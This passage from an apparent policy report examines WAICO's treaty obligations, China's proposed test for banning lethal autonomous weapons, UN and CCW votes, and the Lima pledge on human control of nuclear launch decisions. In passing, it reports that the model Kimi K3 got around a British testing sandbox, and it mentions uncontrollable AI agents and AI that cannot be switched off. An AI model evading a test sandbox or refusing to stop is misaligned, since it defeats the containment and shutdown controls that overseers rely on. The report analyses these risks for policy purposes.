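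An organization founded by treaty normally begins to exist legally when the treaty enters into force, although news reports say that governments "established" WAICO on 16 July, and Xi announced at the conference that it had come into being. Until the treaty enters into force, most of the 38 "founding members" are signatories, whose only duty is not to defeat its purpose. That period can be short. Governments signed the agreement for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed and hosts, in June 2015, and it entered into force that December.

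### Joining an organization and accepting a safety rule

A state that joins an international organization usually promises to pay its share of the budget, let the staff do their work, and cooperate in good faith. A safety rule goes further by limiting what the state, or companies on its territory, may do with a technology. A treaty can contain both kinds of promise or only the first.

Joining an international organization can be separate from accepting limits on a technology, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows. India and Pakistan both belong to the IAEA, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, and both built nuclear weapons without breaking any rule of membership. The duty not to build them comes from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which neither has joined. Japan, also an IAEA member, has joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it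 must let IAEA inspectors verify all its nuclear material.

In the accounts available, joining WAICO resembles joining the IAEA without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ministry's sentence on safe development gives the organization the task of ensuring that AI develops safely, but it assigns nothing to any member and sets no date. None of the accounts mention inspectors or penalties. A member that let a company sell software nobody could switch off would apparently still be in good standing.

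China signed the agreement a month before the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a British testing sandbox. Even if the treaty had been in force, the published summaries describe no obligation for China to tell Indonesia or Pakistan about the incident, or to let WAICO's staff examine the model. Members that use Kimi K3 in their ministries would have had to learn about the problem from the press.

The convention written by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization based in Strasbourg, shows that a treaty on AI can contain rules. It requires its parties to protect human rights when public bodies use AI, and to address the risks from private use. When Armenia signed it in January 2026, the Armenian foreign ministry called it the first legally binding treaty of its kind (*Signing of the Convention on the Protection of Human Rights*, 2026). Parties must adopt measures for transparency and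 oversight, and report on what they have done within two years of joining. The convention has no fines and exempts national defence, so it is hardly strict, but anyone could check whether a government had met its duty to report.

Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the European convention on AI. Japan has signed the convention but is not in the published lists for WAICO. Once Georgia ratifies both, it will have to report to the Council of Europe on how it protects people from harmful uses of AI. Judging by the summaries, WAICO will expect it to take part in cooperation. Neither agreement commits Georgia to a technical test of whether people can stop an advanced system, the subject of most Chinese warnings about loss of control.

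WAICO could still acquire safety rules later. Members of the World Health Organization can adopt health regulations that bind every state that does not opt out in time. Those regulations require a government to report an outbreak within 24 hours of assessing that it might become an international emergency. If WAICO's members gave their assembly a similar power, they could require governments to report AI incidents in the same way, without negotiating a new treaty. The articles on organs and voting therefore matter a great deal, but the official summaries leave them out.

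As a more modest step, WAICO's members could agree on a standard test of whether AI agents stop when told to. The test would probably be voluntary at first and become a legal requirement in any country that wrote it into law.

### The case for joining

Supporters argue mainly that WAICO gives poorer countries a say in AI governance. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese state newspaper, says developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance and that the rules are fragmented and lag behind the technology. It treats China's ratification in under four months as proof of urgency. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), from Chinese state television, presents the organization as an answer to calls from the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

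Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, but the complaint has a basis in fact. Laos, Togo and Dominica were not at Bletchley Park, and the governments that tested models together afterwards were mostly rich. Tehran Times adds that WAICO attaches no conditions about political systems or values to membership, which would attract governments that Western groups exclude. That openness makes safety commitments harder to secure, because a body that admits everybody on equal terms finds it harder to demand anything of its members. Membership is also worth little without a vote that counts, and it is not yet known whether members will have one.

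Shared standards are a more practical benefit. Hao argues that compatible standards, stronger institutions and wider access to technology could lower some of the costs of adopting AI for Asian businesses. A Cambodian hospital could buy software that had passed a test recognized in Jakarta and Shanghai, without needing engineers to repeat it. This would also improve safety if the test covered dangerous failures. However, the functions in the Russian account are about making systems work together, and two unsafe systems can still exchange data perfectly.

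WAICO might also offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, an Indian article on the original proposal, lists all three among the attractions. The published plans do not specify how much of the training would cover testing.

### The case against

Critics see WAICO as an instrument of Chinese influence. China proposed the organization, hosts it, keeps the treaty and was first to ratify. Outlook Business described the 2025 proposal as a counterweight to Western rule-making. According to The Straits Times, the South China Morning Post reported in August that Chinese officials had lobbied ASEAN governments heavily before the signing and offered them "exclusive privileges" for their support. Washington pressed governments to stay away. If companies in member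 states adopt Chinese technical standards, Chinese suppliers will have an advantage there, and some countries may find it expensive to switch later.

WAICO's defenders can reply that every international organization has a host country. The International Monetary Fund is in Washington, and the United States has enough votes to block its most important decisions. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have their own AI policies and are not obviously clients of Beijing. Kazakhstan's president endorsed the September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which China did not, so WAICO's founders can take positions on AI safety that differ from China's.

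WAICO's voting rules would be a better guide to China's influence than the organization's location. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. If WAICO also ties votes to money and China pays most of the budget, poorer members will get the seat that supporters promise but little power. If each member has one vote, China could lose on a question that matters to it, although members that rely on Chinese training and equipment might hesitate to vote against China.

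The other main criticism is that WAICO duplicates the United Nations. The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325, a month after Li's proposal, and the Dialogue first met ten days before the signing in Shanghai. According to the AI Centre at MGIMO, Moscow's diplomatic university, the Dialogue's themes include human oversight, safe and trustworthy AI, and closing AI gaps between countries. WAICO's aims include most of these. A ministry in Vientiane with a handful of AI specialists now has two sets of meetings to attend, besides those of ASEAN. Governments may also choose the forum whose rules suit them best.

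WAICO's supporters answer that it would work with the UN. The Chinese summary refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, Klerk.ru reports that WAICO will treat the UN as the central platform, and Guterres would probably not have come to the ceremony if he saw WAICO as a rival. WAICO could also complement the Panel, which writes reports, and the Dialogue, which holds debates, because neither runs laboratories or training courses. The supporters' answer is weaker on standards, because bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the ITU already write technical standards for AI, and China is an active member of both.

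Disagreements at the UN strengthen the argument for a smaller organization. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Western governments objected in particular to its language on sharing technology. The two AI resolutions of 2024 had passed without a vote. According to the same report, the United States opposed global governance of AI and "shifting responsibility to international organizations" at the Security Council in September, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly.

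WAICO avoids that deadlock by leaving out the countries that disagree. That may be enough for training courses and shared standards, but it is much less useful for preventing a loss of control, because the American companies that build the most advanced models are not based in member states. WAICO's members could still set rules for Chinese developers if China agreed, which would be a considerable achievement. The published accounts of the agreement give no sign that any founder has asked for such rules.

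## What have China and other Asian states pledged on autonomous weapons?

China supports a treaty against autonomous weapons in principle, but the ban it proposes would cover hardly any weapon that an army is likely to buy. It wants all other autonomous weapons to stay under human control and would let each government decide how. Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Kazakhstan also want a treaty, and sooner. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have put more work into voluntary rules, and India has resisted treaty negotiations.

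Neither China nor any other Asian state has yet accepted an international rule written specifically for these weapons. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to draft an instrument within two years, but left open whether it would be binding. Until then, the general law of war applies, which already forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon an army uses.

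### China's five traits

The Geneva talks go back to 2013, when the CCW's members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017. Like the CCW, it decides by consensus.

China backed a binding protocol in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). In April 2018 its diplomats said that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. The same year, as the online essay *China's position on autonomous weapons* recounts, China proposed a narrow definition with five features. It repeated them in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has these traits:

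1. lethality: it carries enough explosive, or another means, to kill;
2. autonomy: no person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
3. impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it;
4. indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
5. evolution: it learns from its surroundings by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

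China suggests that governments could work towards a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". Its model is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, a short treaty against one type of weapon. China says the traits of an unacceptable weapon are "not limited to" these five, so negotiators might add a sixth, which would narrow the ban further if a weapon still had to have every trait.

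China says acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but are "always under human control", meaning that people can suspend them at any time and can use them safely and in line with the law of war. That law requires armies to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. This definition is much more exact than Xi Jinping's use of the phrase for AI in general, because a tester could check whether a weapon stops when ordered to. But it requires less than campaigners usually mean by "meaningful human control", because a person who can suspend a weapon does not have to choose or approve its targets.

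Some weapons also fit neither category. For example, a weapon that nobody can stop but that attacks only tanks lacks some of the five traits that define an unacceptable weapon, yet it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China's paper does not specify what governments should do about such a weapon.

### A weapon that its operator can recall

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area, looks for a target and destroys itself by diving into it. Suppose an army buys one whose operator draws a search area on a map before launch. The munition's software recognizes armoured vehicles by their shape, picks one and attacks without the operator's approval. The operator watches video from the munition and can call it back at any time before impact.

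The table applies China's test to this invented weapon and to two more dangerous versions of it.

| Trait | Operator can recall it | Enemy has jammed the radio link | Link jammed, and software attacks anything that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Probably not, since someone is watching | Yes | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes |
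| Evolution | No | No | No |
| Would China's ban cover it? | No | No | No |

The recallable munition predictably falls outside the ban, and many governments would accept that. The drone in the last column is more troubling. It attacks a school bus as readily as a tank and nobody can call it back, but the ban would not cover it because its software does not learn. Existing law forbids using it in a town, but China's proposed treaty would add no further restriction.

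Few armies would want a weapon that meets the whole test, because it would ignore which side its targets are on and change its own behaviour in ways nobody foresaw. China and other states would therefore give up almost nothing by joining such a ban.

Gerald Mako makes a similar criticism in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US Military Academy. He calls the position comfortable for Beijing because the threshold excludes many systems that China is developing. He also argues that when a weapon has considerable autonomy but some "appropriate" human involvement, it is harder to establish who is responsible if it kills civilians.

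For example, suppose one operator supervises 20 recallable munitions, each of which gives ten seconds' warning before it dives. If five find targets at once, the operator has about two seconds for each. The army could truthfully report that a person was able to suspend every attack, even though the operator might not have looked properly at any of the targets.

The GGE on LAWS has been working with a much wider description. In its *Rolling text* (2025), a lethal autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. It does not have to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn. The second and third versions of the munition would clearly fit, and the first probably would too if its operator did nothing. However, this description only sets which weapons the talks cover, and governments would still have to decide which of them to ban.

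The choice of definition also affects whether people believe autonomous weapons are already in use. AFP, in Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), reports that countries are already using weapons that can select targets and apply force without human intervention. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites a report by the news agency DPA that experts see no evidence yet of *fully* autonomous lethal weapons in use. Both reports could be true under different definitions.

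### China's reply to its critics

China defends the narrow test in the same 2022 paper, partly on practical grounds. The technologies in these weapons also have civilian uses, and China argues that governments will disagree more and achieve less if they widen the subject. An earlier protocol from these talks, on blinding lasers, gives this argument some support. It succeeded partly because it dealt with one weapon that few armies needed.

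China also argues that autonomy is often harmless, because a drone that flies itself while taking photographs raises no humanitarian concern and a weapon can be autonomous at one stage of an attack without striking indiscriminately. This is correct, but the GGE's description already excludes such a drone because it engages no targets.

China's argument from self-defence is more serious. It warns that general bans could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities", and wants the experts to separate defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons against equipment from weapons against people. A ban on every weapon that fires without human approval would cover, for example, a warship's automatic gun, which may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. A crew that had to approve each shot could lose the ship.

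But governments can keep such weapons legal without requiring a banned weapon to have all five traits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, the ship's gun would remain legal, and the munition that hunts armoured vehicles probably would too, with limits on its use. The version that attacks anything that moves would be illegal.

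A treaty could also keep China's list but combine the traits differently, banning weapons that are lethal, autonomous and have at least one of the other three traits. Banning weapons with any one trait would be too broad, because every rifle is lethal and nobody can recall an artillery shell. The combined rule would allow the recallable munition and a ship's gun that the crew can switch off, but it would ban both of the jammed versions. An army would no doubt object that it needs drones that keep working when the enemy jams them. That is the main disagreement, and China's test avoids it.

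China can also reply that the ban is only half of its proposal, since it wants governments to regulate acceptable weapons too. The proposal asks for training, restraint in research, and "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life. Yet under the same paper, countries "should decide on their own specific measures" according to their national situation. On this report's four questions, the proposal gives each government a task but no date, outside inspector or consequence for failing. This would leave the requirement that would affect real weapons, that a person can suspend them at any time, to national policy.

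Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already binds its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. China, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Kazakhstan are parties, while India, Pakistan, Singapore and Sri Lanka are not. Each government carries out its own reviews and does not have to publish them. Mako writes that China reveals very little about its reviews.

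China's support for a treaty is conditional. In 2024 it backed a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and according to Mako, it used almost the same words at the UN in October 2025. Mako takes them to mean after agreement on definitions and scope. The next month, China's *Working paper* (2025) for a CCW meeting called the convention "the most appropriate forum" and stressed consensus and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It did not repeat the proposal for a ban or the phrase "human control".

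At the Security Council in September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu called on governments to prevent lethal autonomous weapons that work without human intervention. If he meant only weapons with all five traits, he was asking them to prevent something that hardly anyone plans to build.

### Treaty, ban or voluntary rules

Other Asian governments disagree with China and with each other, roughly according to how much they expect to rely on such weapons.

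| State | Preferred outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Treaty with bans | Called for a ban in 2013; proposed a legal instrument in 2023 |
| Philippines | Treaty with bans and regulation | Co-sponsored a draft protocol in 2023 |
| Kazakhstan | Treaty with bans and regulation | Co-sponsored the same draft |
| Sri Lanka | Treaty | Supports a binding instrument |
| Japan | Rules based on existing law | Co-wrote draft articles in 2023; says it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons |
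| South Korea | Rules based on existing law | Co-wrote the same articles; co-founded the REAIM summits |
| Singapore | Voluntary principles, with talks at the CCW | National principles for military AI; regional host for REAIM |
| India | No new treaty for now | Voted against the 2023 General Assembly resolution |

Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. India, its larger rival, has more money for military technology, so a ban would probably restrain India more than Pakistan. Both countries used armed drones and loitering munitions in their May 2025 conflict, but many of those would remain legal under a ban on weapons beyond human control.

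In 2023, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and 12 other states proposed a new CCW protocol. According to Mako, it would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, including unpredictable and indiscriminate ones, and required strict human oversight of the rest. A single serious defect would have made a weapon illegal. The CCW's member states did not adopt the proposal.

Two years later, the *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland about the expert group's work listed 44 names, including Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Thailand. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore were not listed, but neither were the Philippines and Sri Lanka, so absence does not show opposition to a treaty.

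In 2023, Japan and South Korea joined the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and Poland in writing draft articles that mostly restate what the law of war already requires. Under these articles, armies must be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, as far as the law demands. A missile that nobody can recall could satisfy the articles if its users know what it will hit, whereas China's definition of an acceptable weapon requires that someone can suspend it.

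South Korea and Japan both have reasons for caution about a treaty. South Korea faces a large North Korean army across a fortified border, has a shrinking population to recruit from, and relies on its alliance with the United States. Japan also has few recruits, and it has many islands to defend. Its promise not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons is a national policy, which a later government could change.

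India chaired the GGE in its first years and has consistently wanted the discussion to stay there. It considers a new binding instrument premature. India and China agree on the forum and on the need for consensus, but they differ over the outcome, at least on paper, since China says it eventually wants a treaty.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly usually confirms the result in December. The figures below are committee votes, except for the last row, which gives the full Assembly's vote on a separate resolution by South Korea and the Netherlands about military AI in general. A dash means the state's vote is unconfirmed.

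| Date | Main request | For–against–abstaining | China | India | Other seven Asian states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | 164–5–8 | Abstained | Against | None against or abstaining |
| November 2024 | New talks open to all UN members | 161–3–13 | — | Abstained | None against |
| November 2025 | The CCW should complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156–5–8 | Abstained | — | — |
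| October 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163–5–9 | Abstained | Not against | None against |
| December 2024 (military AI) | A report on states' views | 159–2–5 | For | — | — |

Each of the four resolutions on autonomous weapons asked for more than the last, but support hardly changed. The first asked for a study (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023). The 2024 resolution created a new UN forum (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations*, 2024), and the next asked the CCW to finish its preparatory work (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The campaign's members want a treaty, but the voting totals are not disputed.

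Small changes in the vote totals mean little, since they partly reflect which states were present. In 2023 the number in favour fell from 164 in committee to 152 in the full Assembly. In 2024 it rose from 161 to 166, partly because five states that had not voted yes in committee did so in the final vote, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains.

China's abstention in 2023 fitted its view that the CCW was the right place for this subject. That view explains less about its position in 2025, because that year's resolution asked the CCW itself to complete the work. China probably objected to the timetable, or to describing negotiations as the next step before governments had agreed which weapons to ban. Its "conditions" fit either objection.

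North Korea, Russia, Belarus, Israel and the United States voted against the 2026 resolution. China abstained with Iran, Saudi Arabia and six others. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's attitude as "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. An abstention lets Beijing avoid both voting with Washington and explicitly committing to negotiate.

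China found the South Korean and Dutch resolution easier to support. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but it did not define human control or call for treaty negotiations.

### The REAIM summits

South Korea and the Netherlands also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover all military uses of AI, including weapons, logistics and intelligence. The summits' texts are non-binding.

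| Summit | Text | China | United States | On human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Joined | Joined | People should remain responsible and accountable for decisions |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Did not join | Joined | "Appropriate human involvement", with measures on human judgment and control over the use of force |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Joint declaration | Did not join | Did not join | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command |

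The Call to Action concerns responsibility, which is easier to promise than control because a general can be accountable for a weapon he could not have stopped. The Seoul text also included control over the use of force, but each army could decide what level of control was "appropriate". Its passage on nuclear weapons may have influenced China's decision not to join. About 60 states joined each text.

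Support fell sharply at the summit in Spain, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China declined to sign, but Li Chijiang, who led its delegation, told the summit that countries should "ensure that relevant weapon systems always remain under human control". He also asked them to stop pursuing "absolute military advantage". China's ambassador Li Song had made the same point at the 2021 CCW review conference, according to South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

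China's summary of Li Chijiang's speech does not explain why he left without signing the declaration. Geopolitechs translates an explanation by Jin Liang of the Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper. Jin writes that China doubts vague terms such as "responsible use", fears that the framework would preserve Western technological dominance, and needs room to develop its own military AI. He adds that the declaration is not binding, is hard to verify, and that signing it has limited value.

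These reasons do not fit together well. A non-binding text could hardly restrict Chinese research much, and an objection to vagueness would also apply to "always under human control". His remark that China is catching up and wants to avoid limits seems the most plausible, though he is a journalist and does not speak for the government. He says the United States has much the same motive because it wants to keep its lead.

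### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. As part of the preparation, the GGE, chaired by the Netherlands, had agreed in September on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. AFP reported that 128 countries had agreed to it. The CCW has 128 parties, so this probably means that no government objected, not that each one endorsed the text separately.

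China had wanted a common definition before negotiating a treaty, and the agreement gave the GGE one. If the agreed text kept the wording of the 2025 draft, China also accepted a description of these weapons that leaves out the last three of the five traits China lists. It could still insist on all five when governments choose which weapons to ban.

Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference to move towards a binding instrument with clear prohibitions. In 2023 he and the ICRC's president had called on governments to conclude one by 2026. Russia then stopped the conference from adopting its agenda because it objected to how observers such as the European Union and campaign groups would take part. According to DPA in IBTimes UK, Russia wanted them to speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it. The dispute led to several formal meetings being cancelled.

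The members reached a compromise on 21 November. The GGE has two years to develop an instrument and must recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was "still open", according to the Turkish news service Anews. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on one.

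The new mandate goes further than the previous one. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) reports that in November 2023 the CCW asked the experts only to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The GGE now has to produce the instrument itself, so it must address the instrument's legal force, although it may fail to agree on it. The date applies to the experts' work, and no government has to stop developing or using a weapon in the meantime.

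The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States had proposed taking five years to write non-binding guidelines. The two-year mandate therefore gave the treaty's supporters a faster process, but its opponents could still refuse a treaty at the end.

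No public record shows what China told the conference. Reports in The Straits Times, Anews, The News International and IBTimes UK neither quote its delegation nor list it among the opponents. Since the CCW decides by consensus, China must at least have let the mandate pass. It may have supported the mandate in the closed talks, or raised objections that journalists did not hear about.

The outcome suited the position China had set out a year earlier. The CCW remains the main forum, its decisions still require consensus, and China has made no promise about a treaty. China may also have seen little reason to resist publicly while Russia and the United States were doing so. The next two years will test that guess about its motives. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, expects the work to help determine which weapons the law should ban and which it should regulate. China has proposed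 the same division since 2022, so its delegates will have to show whether they would accept a ban on any weapon that armies want.

### The statement with the Netherlands

Four days after the conference ended, Foreign Minister Wang Yi met his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, in Beijing. The Netherlands was an obvious partner on this subject because it had chaired the GGE, co-founded REAIM and co-sponsored the resolution on military AI. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026) has one sentence on military AI, in which the two governments favour stronger "multilateral governance" and back the UN in playing its "due role".

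The statement does not mention autonomous weapons or human control. In Spain, Li Chijiang had spoken of the UN's "due role", so that phrase probably came from the Chinese side. It is also convenient, since China and the Netherlands could each decide what role is due. Similarly, governments that want a treaty and those that want a voluntary code could both endorse "multilateral governance".

El Balad, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that the two countries agreed on the need for international *rules* on the military use of AI, which is stronger than the wording they signed. Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, calls the inclusion of military AI a very positive signal. That seems fair up to a point, since China's statements with Vietnam, Malaysia and Cambodia contain nothing on the subject.

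The firmest commitment, in another paragraph, is that the two governments "agreed to hold" bilateral consultations on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. The Chinese version, published by Xinhua, limits non-proliferation to *nuclear* non-proliferation, but arms control is broad enough in either language to include autonomous weapons. The statement gives no date for the consultations. Dutch officials could use them to ask their Chinese counterparts whether a drone should be legal if nobody can recall it but its software cannot learn.

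## What has been pledged about AI and nuclear weapons?

Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government appears to have withdrawn the pledge. But it is not in China's list of outcomes from Xi's summit with President Donald Trump in September 2026, or in the declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

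Human control has to work differently for nuclear missiles than for drones. In the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, China's standard for an acceptable weapon requires that people can suspend it at any time. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so people have to exercise all their control before then.

### One sentence, three accounts

The two governments published separate accounts of the Lima meeting rather than a joint text. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) and a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), about three and a half hours apart on the same morning.

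| Subject | US account | China's main account (08:28) | Chinese spokesperson (12:04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need | Leaders "stressed" the need | Leaders "affirmed" the need |
| Risks of AI systems | "Address the risks" and "improve AI safety" | Nothing | "Deal with risks" and "make AI safer" |
| Military AI in general | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
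| International cooperation on AI | Included | Included | Included |

The three accounts have the same wording on nuclear weapons except for the verb. All of them refer to "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". With either verb, the presidents described a need without promising any action to meet it.

The accounts differ more in the surrounding sentences. China's first account presented AI only as a field for cooperation, apart from one agreed line on nuclear weapons. The spokesperson's version restored the passages on AI's risks and on military AI, so China accepted them. The first account may have left them out because it gave so much space to Xi's own remarks. The Chinese text asks for a responsible "attitude" where the American one asks for a responsible "manner" of development, but this could easily be a matter of translation.

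In all of these accounts, the nuclear sentence appears in a passage about AI but does not mention AI itself. Xinhua's short news item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit by adding the words "instead of AI". Read literally, the official wording is slightly broader and would also rule out a simple timer that launched missiles without anyone's approval.

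American officials treated the published accounts as the record of what the presidents had agreed. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the agreement would "be reflected in the readout", according to a transcript held by the American Presidency Project. He called it the first such statement by the two countries. WUTC (2024), an American public radio station, reported that China had never made one before.

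A leader's public words can create a legal duty even without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice found that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But France had said plainly what it would do, and a court would find it much harder to identify a promise in two presidents' agreement that human control is needed.

### What the sentence leaves out

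The Lima sentence covers only the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. Before that decision, satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, software sorts real launches from false alarms, and officers brief the leader and present possible responses. If the leader orders a strike, crews carry it out.

The pledge leaves out early-warning systems, which have made serious errors. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. If Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide how to respond, based on false information. An officer might find it harder to doubt an AI system that reported the same launches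 with 99 percent confidence.

The sentence also doesn't cover advice on targets. A program could rank a dozen possible strikes and estimate the deaths from each, and a frightened president might approve the first on the list. That president would be in much the same position as the operator Article 36 describes, who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on.

The Lima pledge has a third gap, because AI used with conventional weapons could push a country toward nuclear use without either president breaking the pledge. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If an American AI system chose targets for conventional strikes in a war over Taiwan and put DF-26 launchers near the top of its list, Chinese commanders might conclude that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces, and advise their leaders to use those forces before losing them.

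It is also unclear whether the pledges allow a leader to decide in advance to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible if an attack killed its leadership. Perimeter reportedly kept a few officers in the chain of command, but a government could remove such officers and argue that the leader who switched the system on had already made the decision.

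The Biden administration had already made a broader pledge in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. "Informing" would cover at least some of the work of warning systems and advisers. The Blueprint for Action from the REAIM summit in Seoul used similar language two months before Lima, and China did not join it. American negotiators may well have settled for the narrower Lima wording because Beijing would accept it.

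Finally, there is no way to check compliance. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not the software that sorts warnings inside a command centre. Neither government would let the other inspect that software, because the inspectors might learn how to disable it. The pledge also sets no date, and its only foreseeable breach would be a launch that no person had ordered, when it would be too late for a complaint to do much good.

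### From Lima to the 2026 dialogues

The pledge did not lead to regular talks on its subject. American and Chinese officials had held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they were not thought to have discussed nuclear decisions there, according to *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) from VOV, Vietnam's state radio. It was unclear at the time whether the Lima meeting would change this, and Biden left office two months later. In May 2026, the news agency AFP reported in The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* that little further cooperation had followed.

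Trump visited Beijing that month, and he and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it more narrowly, as a "protocol" that would in particular keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the topics might be broader than in 2024 and might include, for example, the effect of AI on young people's employment. He also thought separate meetings on American chip exports might improve the atmosphere.

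Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments again published separate accounts. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, said the next exchange would take place "by" November, and reported that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. The newspaper took the November exchange to be the presidents' expected meeting in Shenzhen, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a separate AI dialogue.

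The incident channel goes further than Lima in giving officials something to set up. But the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) points out that the White House did not specify who would run it, how it would work or which incidents it would cover. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. An AI agent that broke into a military warning network could be both an AI incident and the start of a nuclear crisis, and officials would need to know which channel to use.

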